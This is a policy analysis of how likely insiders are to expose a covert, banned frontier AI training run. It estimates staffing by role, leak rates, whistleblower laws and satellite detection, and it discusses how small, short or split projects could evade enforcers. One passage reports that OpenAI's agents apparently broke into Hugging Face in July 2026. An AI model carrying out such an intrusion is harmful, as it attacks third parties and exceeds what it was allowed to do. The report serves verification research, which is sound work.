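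Recruitment creates insiders, because some people will refuse the job after learning what it is. If one in three refuses, a project that hires fifty engineers has to approach seventy-five. The other twenty-five know something about the project and have no stake in it. Refusals could be much more common under a ban. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* informally guesses that making the research a crime would reduce total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. That guess also allows for lost investment, so it cannot be read directly as a refusal rate.

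### What each role would reveal

An insider can know that a large model is being trained without knowing that a rule forbids it. For each kind of work, the table below gives a judgement of whether the people doing it would know each of these facts, assuming that managers tell them only what the task requires.

| Role | Would they know about the model? | Would they know that it is prohibited? |
|---|---|---|
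| Research | Yes | Yes, unless managers falsely claim to have approval |
| Data | Usually, from the volume of text | Often, if they know the model's size |
| Training software | Yes | Yes, with the same exception |
| Cluster operation | Probably, from how the chips behave | Only if they know the rule and the site's status |
| Security | Senior staff yes, guards no | Senior staff probably |
| Management | Yes | Yes |
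| Finance | Perhaps, from the invoices | Only those who deal with legal risk |
| Chip supply | They would know of the chips, not the model | Perhaps, if the delivery bypasses official tracking |
| Construction and power | They would know of a data centre at most | Rarely |

The answers in the last column depend heavily on how the authority writes its rule. If the offence is training above 10^24 FLOP, an insider has to know roughly how much computation the run uses to recognise a violation. Researchers can work this out from the size of the model and its training data. A technician who replaces broken parts would have to estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the run, and also know that the chips were training a model rather than running a finished one.

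The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would make violations much easier for insiders to recognize. It forbids keeping more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. A technician, delivery driver or accountant who knew that hundreds of these chips were in a building that inspectors never visited could report a violation without understanding anything about AI.

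If a rule only requires developers to declare large runs, few people may know when a company breaks it. Everyone on the training team might know about the model while only a manager and a lawyer knew that the company had not declared it. Managers could falsely tell the team that the run had been declared or, under a rule that requires approval, that it had been approved. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that interviewers ask employees to check the company's declarations against what they know. An authority could also let staff look up whether it had approved the run they were working on.

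Some technical clues would be hard to hide from the people who operate the cluster. According to Scher and colleagues, training with 2025 methods requires far more communication between chips than running a finished model does. An engineer who installed the network could therefore infer the cluster's purpose from the equipment.

What finance staff learn about a training run depends on the size of the organization. Arcee spent $20 million on the Trinity run, nearly half of all the capital it had raised, so its accountants and directors almost certainly knew about it. The same amount would be a small item in the budget of a large technology company or a defence ministry. Larger projects would be more visible, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a covert project might leave a substantial money trail through its purchases of chips and other data-centre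 components. A purchasing clerk who saw several of those orders could learn more about the project than a senior colleague who saw only the total.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the most relevant AI hardware companies employ about one million people, but very few of them would handle any one order. If each server held eight chips, a cluster the size of Arcee's would fill 256 servers, which people would have to sell, ship, unload and connect. Those people could say how many chips arrived and where, but probably not what the customer did with them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the chip manufacturer TSMC and Amazon's cloud-computing business have about 100,000 employees each, too many to send to a secure site where they could speak confidentially. It suggests choosing the most relevant employees, though this would miss others.

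Strict security also adds people. According to AI Frontiers, a highly secure national AI project would require measures such as servers with no outside connection and investigations of suppliers to find hidden weaknesses in the equipment. The specialists doing this work would have to learn a lot about what they were protecting.

All these figures assume one site or a few. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that training across many sites takes a much larger workforce than training at one.

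### Whether training work can be divided

Compartmentalization could keep some of these people only partly informed, if the work allowed it. AI companies publish little about who inside them may see what. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a national AI project would require, argues that cultural and economic reasons prevent AI laboratories from adopting the security culture the technology requires. A covert project that hired staff from these laboratories would have to change their working habits.

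OpenAI's work on GPT-4.5 suggests that the central part of training is hard to divide between separate teams. According to Weights & Biases, the model's designers and the people who ran the computing infrastructure worked together to choose the model's shape and many of its training settings. A choice that seems good in theory may run slowly on the available chips, so each group needs to know what the other is doing.

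Dividing the team would also make faults harder to trace. During the GPT-4.5 run, a rare error in a basic function for adding numbers produced wrong results without stopping the program, and isolating it took the team extensive work. Such an error could come from the data, the model's code, the standard software or a faulty chip, and an engineer who could examine only one of these would struggle to rule out the others. A divided team could still find the fault, but it might take longer, while thousands of expensive chips produced useless results.

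The work around this central part is easier to divide. In July and August 2025, Schons and colleagues tested eight outside organizations by giving each three days to extend an existing codebase with a method for making a model forget selected information. Three scored above 90 per cent and another two earned a conditional recommendation. Outsiders can therefore do demanding technical work on one well-defined part. Schons and colleagues also found that even very capable consultancies preferred someone else, such as a senior researcher, to set the goals and direct the research. A project divided this way would still need several integrators.

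The same probably applies to the people who clean text, maintain hardware and guard the building. Someone cleaning text may not need to know how large the model is, and a hardware technician may not need to see the training code. The engineers who keep the run going are much less likely to remain unaware of what they are training.

AI assistants may weaken the divisions that do exist. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company, told Fortune (2026) that if every intelligence analyst's assistant knew all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window." A coding assistant that could search all of a training project's files would create the same problem, because a data specialist could learn about the model by asking the assistant. Managers could restrict which files the assistant can search, but it would then be less useful for the faults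 that involve several parts of the system.

### How far AI agents could replace staff

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could shrink the team. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's contribution. Cutting jobs by the same share would reduce a team of fifty to 37. The actual reduction could be smaller, because employees still supervised the work that Claude led, and a company may use the time it saves to run more experiments rather than employ fewer people.

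Other evidence from 2026 suggests that skilled staff are still needed. Help Net Security reported in September that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases cannot establish a general rate, but they suggest that the agents were better at carrying out research than at judging whether it was sound.

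Schons and colleagues got a worse result a year earlier, when they ran GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 eight times each on the task they had set the consultancies. Every run scored between 30 and 40 per cent. Agents have improved so quickly since then that this result should carry little weight for a project starting now.

Agents could replace more of a covert project's staff if the team were repeating a published method, because that work is mostly engineering. Advancing the frontier would depend more on research judgement, which the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues seemed to lack. In either case, people would still have to deliver chips, connect power and repair machines.

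Automation might eventually remove most of the informed insiders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that AI systems could develop autonomous weapons without human workers who might blow the whistle, and the same reasoning applies to AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds that AI systems are easy to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers. It also says that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than similar monitoring of people. However, the authority could not monitor systems running on hardware it did not know about.

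### Three scenarios

The headcounts below are judgements based on the teams described above and on what each role requires. In the small scenario, an existing company uses published methods to train a model on about 2,000 chips in a data centre that already exists. In the middle scenario, the project does a training run several times larger, carries out some original research and installs new chips in an existing building. In the large scenario, a state or a major company tries to match the leading developers, builds a new data centre and protects it against foreign spies.

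Each cell gives the number of informed insiders, who know about both the training and the prohibition, followed by the number of partly informed insiders.

| Role | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 5 / 0 | 15 / 0 | 100 / 50 |
| Data | 3 / 0 | 8 / 15 | 40 / 150 |
| Training software | 6 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 100 / 50 |
| Cluster operation | 2 / 6 | 10 / 25 | 40 / 200 |
| Security | 1 / 1 | 4 / 10 | 20 / 100 |
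| Management | 2 / 0 | 8 / 0 | 30 / 0 |
| Finance | 1 / 2 | 3 / 10 | 10 / 50 |
| Chip supply | 0 / 6 | 2 / 20 | 10 / 200 |
| Construction and power | 0 / 5 | 0 / 40 | 0 / 300 |
| **Total** | **20 / 20** | **70 / 120** | **350 / 1,100** |

The phrase "dozens of engineers" best fits the middle scenario, which has 53 informed people in research, data, software and cluster roles. Another 17 in security, management, finance and chip supply would also know what the project was. Counting only the engineers would therefore miss about a quarter of the informed insiders and all 120 partly informed ones.

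If each partly informed insider counts for a tenth of an informed one, the effective number of insiders is 22 in the small scenario, 82 in the middle one and 460 in the large one. If each counts for half, as they might when a leak reaches an inspector, the numbers rise to 30, 130 and 900.

The second weighting also limits how much automation can reduce the effective number. Suppose that, in the middle scenario, agents replace 21 of the 43 informed people in research, data and training software, and nobody else. The effective number falls by about a quarter, from 82 to 61, if partial accounts count for a tenth, but by only a sixth, from 130 to 109, if they count for half.

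The small scenario is the least certain, because it assumes that all of the company's existing staff would agree to take part. An employee who refused would already know about the company's chips, methods and people. The large scenario leaves out perhaps thousands of builders who would know only that they were working on a data centre. None of the three scenarios counts people who refused a job, staff who left during the project or relatives whom insiders told.

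## How long a covert training project could stay secret

Given a rough headcount and an assumed leak rate, the constant-rate formula can estimate how likely insiders are to expose a covert AI project. The following table applies leak rates from earlier cases to fifty and two hundred informed insiders over two years.

| Source of the rate | *p* per year | 50 insiders | 200 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
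| Grimes's lowest (all NSA staff) | 0.0004% | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| Leak referrals among US clearance holders | 0.0026% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Grimes's highest (FBI forensic staff) | 0.025% | 2.4% | 9% |
| Corporate cases without Siemens, low | 0.07% | 7% | 24% |
| Known Soviet spies at Los Alamos | 0.1% | 10% | 33% |
| Corporate cases without Siemens, high | 0.28% | 24% | 67% |
| FBI hair analysts | 0.44% | 36% | 83% |
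| Assumed | 1% | 63% | 98% |

With fifty insiders, the estimated risk of a leak ranges from 0.04 per cent to 63 per cent, depending on the assumed leak rate. Quadrupling the number of insiders at most quadruples that risk. A better estimate of the leak rate would therefore improve the forecast more than an exact count of the staff.

### Which rates suit a company

The first three rates are too low for a small company team, because most of the people they count probably had nothing to reveal.

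The corporate range of 0.07 to 0.28 per cent fits best because it counts only people who probably knew the secret, and their employers, like an AI company, could dismiss or sue them but not imprison them. It is still a weak basis for a forecast, because it relies on three exposures and the true rates could be about a third as high if most corporate schemes never come to light. But staff might find a prohibited AI project much more alarming than a rigged emissions test, so rates of 0.44 or 1 per cent are also worth considering.

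For a state project, the Los Alamos rate is the closest match, because it counts leaks to a foreign government.

The next table applies the corporate range to the three staffing scenarios. It uses the effective number of insiders, which counts each partly informed person as a tenth of an informed one.

| Scenario (effective insiders) | Six months | One year | Two years | Five years | Even chance of exposure after |
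|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (22) | 1–3% | 2–6% | 3–12% | 7–27% | 11–45 years |
| Middle (82) | 3–11% | 6–21% | 11–37% | 25–68% | 3–12 years |
| Large (460) | 15–47% | 28–72% | 47–92% | 80% to over 99% | 6 months to 2 years |

On these figures, insiders would probably not expose a project of a few dozen people before it finished. Even at the low rate, they would have a roughly even chance of exposing a project of several hundred people within two years.

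If each partly informed person counted as half a fully informed one, as they might with an inspector, the two-year ranges would rise to 4–15 per cent for the small scenario, 17–52 per cent for the middle one and 72–99 per cent for the large one. The figures for short projects may also be too low, because people may be most likely to report a secret soon after they learn it.

Giving equal weight to rates of 0.07, 0.28 and 1 per cent would put the middle scenario's risk at about 43 per cent over two years. That is a reasonable estimate for someone who needs a single figure, but it depends heavily on the assumed 1 per cent rate.

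### What could make insiders more willing to report

Beri and Baker found signs of a moral motive in at least 87 per cent of their whistleblower cases. AI staff already express alarm in public. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement on the speed of AI development. In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI could "kill us all in a decade", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

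If all the signatories were among the roughly 5,000 technical staff of the top AI companies, more than one in five of those staff signed. That share is an upper limit, since some signatories probably had other jobs or worked elsewhere. At that share, a random team of fifty would include about eleven signatories. If, for illustration, the annual leak rate were 3 per cent for each signatory and 0.1 per cent for everyone else, the team's chance of exposure within two years would be 52 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for a team with no signatories.

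A covert project would probably be closer to the second case, because the people most troubled by such work are the most likely to refuse it. An authority might therefore hear more from people who turned the project down than from those who joined.

Insiders also risk less by reporting if they can easily find another job. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on whether AI companies could hide very rapid progress, observes that most people at these companies could earn a decent salary elsewhere. A ban might weaken this effect by leaving fewer legal jobs for people with frontier skills.

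Rewards have the best evidence behind them. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the sanctions it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which treats the programme as a model for AI. Dyck and colleagues' data on health-care frauds suggest that rewards could roughly triple employees' share of exposures. If rewards also tripled the leak rate in the middle scenario, the two-year risk would rise from 11–37 per cent to 29–75 per cent. The true effect could be smaller, because employees' share of exposures can triple without the yearly leak rate tripling.

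If a company were fined $20 million, the amount Arcee spent on its training run, a whistleblower whose reward was a share of the fine would receive $2 million to $6 million. But a government would not fine itself for its own covert project, so a treaty would need a separate reward fund.

### Laws and reporting channels in late 2026

American whistleblower laws generally protect people who report violations of the law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that these laws did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the letter to argue for a law specific to AI. A ban on frontier training, or a duty to declare it, would partly close this gap, since an insider who reported a covert run would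 be reporting a violation.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. The bill would forbid retaliation against current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law on AI or failures to respond to a specific danger. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill offers whistleblowers no rewards and was still pending in early November 2026. Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block.

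The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a House discussion draft from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, also contained a section on protection from retaliation. He and his co-author, Lori Trahan, later split the draft into eleven bills, and its safety provisions went into the FRONTIER Act (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By December Trahan was reworking that bill and might advance it without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Any of these bills not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

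*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) named whistleblower protection as a key way to make AI companies more transparent. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, now protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law. But it covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents, and only developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. That threshold is a hundred times the limit in the draft treaty, so a company that had only done a run like Arcee's would not be covered. Even at a larger company, an engineer who kept the chips running would probably not qualify for protection.

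The European Union's AI Office opened an anonymous online channel in November 2025 for reporting violations of the AI Act, and EU whistleblower protection was due to cover such reports from August 2026. Developers that sell in the EU must notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. An insider at such a company could therefore already report an undeclared training run of that size, although the run itself would be legal.

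The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a US Senate bill, would pay people who report illegal chip exports a share of the resulting fines. People in the supply chain could earn these rewards even if they had never heard of the training project. Lau and colleagues name four chip-export bills whose provisions lawmakers hoped to add to the year-end defence bill, but this bill is not one of them.

### What could keep insiders quiet

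According to Sayidali and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage. Someone on a covert project could not count on media coverage to protect their equity, because it would expose the project, and the company's shares might be worth little afterwards.

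Confidentiality agreements can also deter people who are legally free to speak. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* refers to allegations that AI companies use restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements that discourage current and former employees from making disclosures. A private contract generally cannot bar someone from reporting a crime to the authorities, but an engineer may not know this or may not be able to afford a lawyer to confirm it.

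Fear of retaliation is reasonable. Employers retaliated in 57 to 67 per cent of the cases that Beri and Baker studied, and reporting often damaged the whistleblower's career. Only 13 per cent of the whistleblowers sought anonymity, but that figure comes from famous cases and is probably too low for whistleblowers in general. In a team of twenty, anonymity might offer little protection, because a detailed report could reveal its author.

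Loyalty's effect on secrecy is harder to estimate than that of equity. Staff may believe that their company is more careful than its rivals, or that their country would lose a dangerous race if it stopped. Someone who thought the ban was a mistake would feel no guilt about breaking it. The essay on secret intelligence explosions suggests that social pressure could also keep employees quiet, especially if they came to see AI as a matter of national security.

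Small teams and short projects lower the risk of exposure. If ten people knew a secret for six months, the chance of exposure would be about 0.4 to 1.4 per cent at the corporate rates, and 5 per cent at the assumed rate of 1 per cent per person per year. AI agents could make projects of that size more plausible.

Replacing staff with agents could also expose a covert project in new ways. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the technology company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out. If a covert project's agents did something similar, they could attract investigators even if no one on the team leaked anything.

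### What AI company employees have disclosed

The prominent disclosures of 2025 and 2026 provide little evidence about how well an AI company could keep a training run secret. Two involved employees leaving AI companies, and neither revealed a hidden model. The Anthropic researcher who resigned in September warned about AI in general. In January, Sayidali and colleagues report, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI alleged misconduct, which she denies, and said her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal.

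In September 2026, after a press report, Google confirmed a breach that had occurred about four months earlier, during a May test of its Gemini model. The delay does not show that Google meant to conceal the breach, because companies can take months to investigate an incident and may have no duty to announce it. It is also hard to count the press report as a leak without knowing where the reporters got their information.

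These years don't provide a reliable estimate of *p*, because there may have been no prohibited training run to expose, and most technical staff would probably not have known of one. If 5,000 technical staff worked for two years and none exposed a covert run, a common statistical rule would put the leak rate below about 0.03 per cent per person per year. That figure would be misleading because it treats all 10,000 person-years as time in which someone knew of a run and could have exposed it.

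### The dispute over relying on insiders

Designers of AI agreements generally want insiders to be one safeguard among several. One proposal for overseeing projects with thousands of high-end chips combines six largely independent approaches. Of these, one uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on personnel, for example through whistleblower programmes. Attached devices cannot help at an undeclared site, so the personnel approaches would matter more there.

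Scher and colleagues consider verification practical because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. A large project would therefore probably attract attention even if its staff said nothing. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, whistleblower programmes and interviews should work, but tracking chips is preferable to trying to detect secret data centres.

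*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* is more pessimistic about detecting the research that precedes a large run. It cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. The paper concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to detect covert projects.

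Aaron Scher is the first author of all three works, so they should not count as independent opinions. They are compatible, because a large training run can be easy to notice even if the experiments behind it are not. Calling whistleblowers one of the best methods does not imply that they would catch most projects, since even the best method could have a low chance of success when so little is visible from outside.

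*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* makes the strongest case that a covert training project could stay secret. It describes a secret intelligence explosion as "somewhat unlikely, but plausible". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass people in every important field. A few scientists might direct thousands of AI workers, so few employees would have to know. The critical period might last only a few months, and the company would have built most of its data centres beforehand. From outside, these would look much like data centres that serve ordinary customers.

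The author also doubts that an employee's warning would persuade the public in time, because people have grown used to exaggerated claims about AI. A reader replied that a whistleblower would need proof, such as logs of the model at work or a large set of internal messages. The author then became somewhat more optimistic that insiders could make credible claims.

The essay acknowledges several obstacles to secrecy. A company might need customers to improve its models and investors to pay for them, foreign intelligence services might discover the work, and the power demand would be hard to hide. The essay also concerns a company whose research is still legal. An authority enforcing a ban could demand the logs itself and would not have to persuade the public. Scepticism about AI hype would then matter less, but the small team and the short time would still help the project stay secret.

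### When insiders and physical detection fail together

Insider reports and physical detection both work less well on small projects, although they seem to be independent safeguards. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, finds that satellites can usually identify a data centre with the computing power of about 10,000 H100 chips. Such a data centre draws around 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building of its size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100 chips, all the equipment fits in a 12-metre container.

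A satellite-image classifier cited in the paper found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four is a small number, but the result fits the paper's point about cooling equipment. Small data centres are also hard to identify from electricity records, because there may be 10,000 to 30,000 data centres that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use a similar amount of power.

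The large scenario would therefore give an authority both a conspicuous building to find and hundreds of potential informants, while the small one might give it neither. Suppose satellites have a 90 per cent chance of finding a large project and a 10 per cent chance of finding a small one. Suppose also that insiders would expose the large project 70 per cent of the time and the small one 8 per cent. If the two methods are independent for projects of the same size, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97 per cent for the large project and 17 per cent for the small one.

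If half of all covert projects were large and half small, satellites and insiders together would reveal 57 per cent of them. Someone who knew only the average success rates, 50 per cent for satellites and 39 per cent for insiders, and treated the two methods as independent would expect 70 per cent. Most of the projects that both methods missed would be small.

Each method can also make up for the other's weaknesses. If a technician gives inspectors an address, they don't have to search thousands of similar buildings. Investigators who find an unexplained data centre know whose staff to interview. Splitting the chips among several small sites would make them harder to see from above but, as Rahman found, would require many more workers.

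Investigators can combine sales records with insiders' reports to look for hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think much of the remainder could be traced too, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. Someone who had sold or installed some of those chips could help find them. If a project deliberately hides its site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips would go undetected, and they suggest also using whistleblower programmes in such cases.

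### Whether exposure would come in time

A report has to arrive early enough for someone to stop the training. Arcee's run took 33 days, and in the middle scenario the corporate rates imply only a 0.5 to 2 per cent chance of exposure during a run of that length. Nearly all the time in which a report could be useful comes before the run, while the project is recruiting people, acquiring chips and testing its methods.

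An authority also needs time to act after it believes a report. Suppose it takes three months to get access to the site and stop the work. In the middle scenario, this delay only slightly lowers the chance that a two-year project is exposed in time to be stopped, from 11–37 per cent to 10–33 per cent. For a six-month project, the chance falls from 3–11 per cent to 1–6 per cent. If the authority needed six months, even a report on the first day would come too late to stop the shorter project.

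Legal powers do not guarantee quick action. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets members demand short-notice inspections of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, no country has ever used this power. WLRN reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would let the US commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the development posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Until such a law exists, an insider could convince an American official that a training run was dangerous, but the official might still have no clear power to stop it.

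An authority can avoid some of the delay by questioning staff before anyone comes forward. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that companies regularly submit statements, signed by five or more employees from different divisions, that no prohibited research is under way or planned. An insider who knew of such research could no longer just stay silent if asked to sign, but would have to lie or refuse. If five informed insiders each independently had a 10 per cent chance of refusing, there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one refused. The paper warns that this would not work against a highly competent adversary. For example, a company could choose signatories who knew nothing about the project, so the authority would do better to choose them itself.
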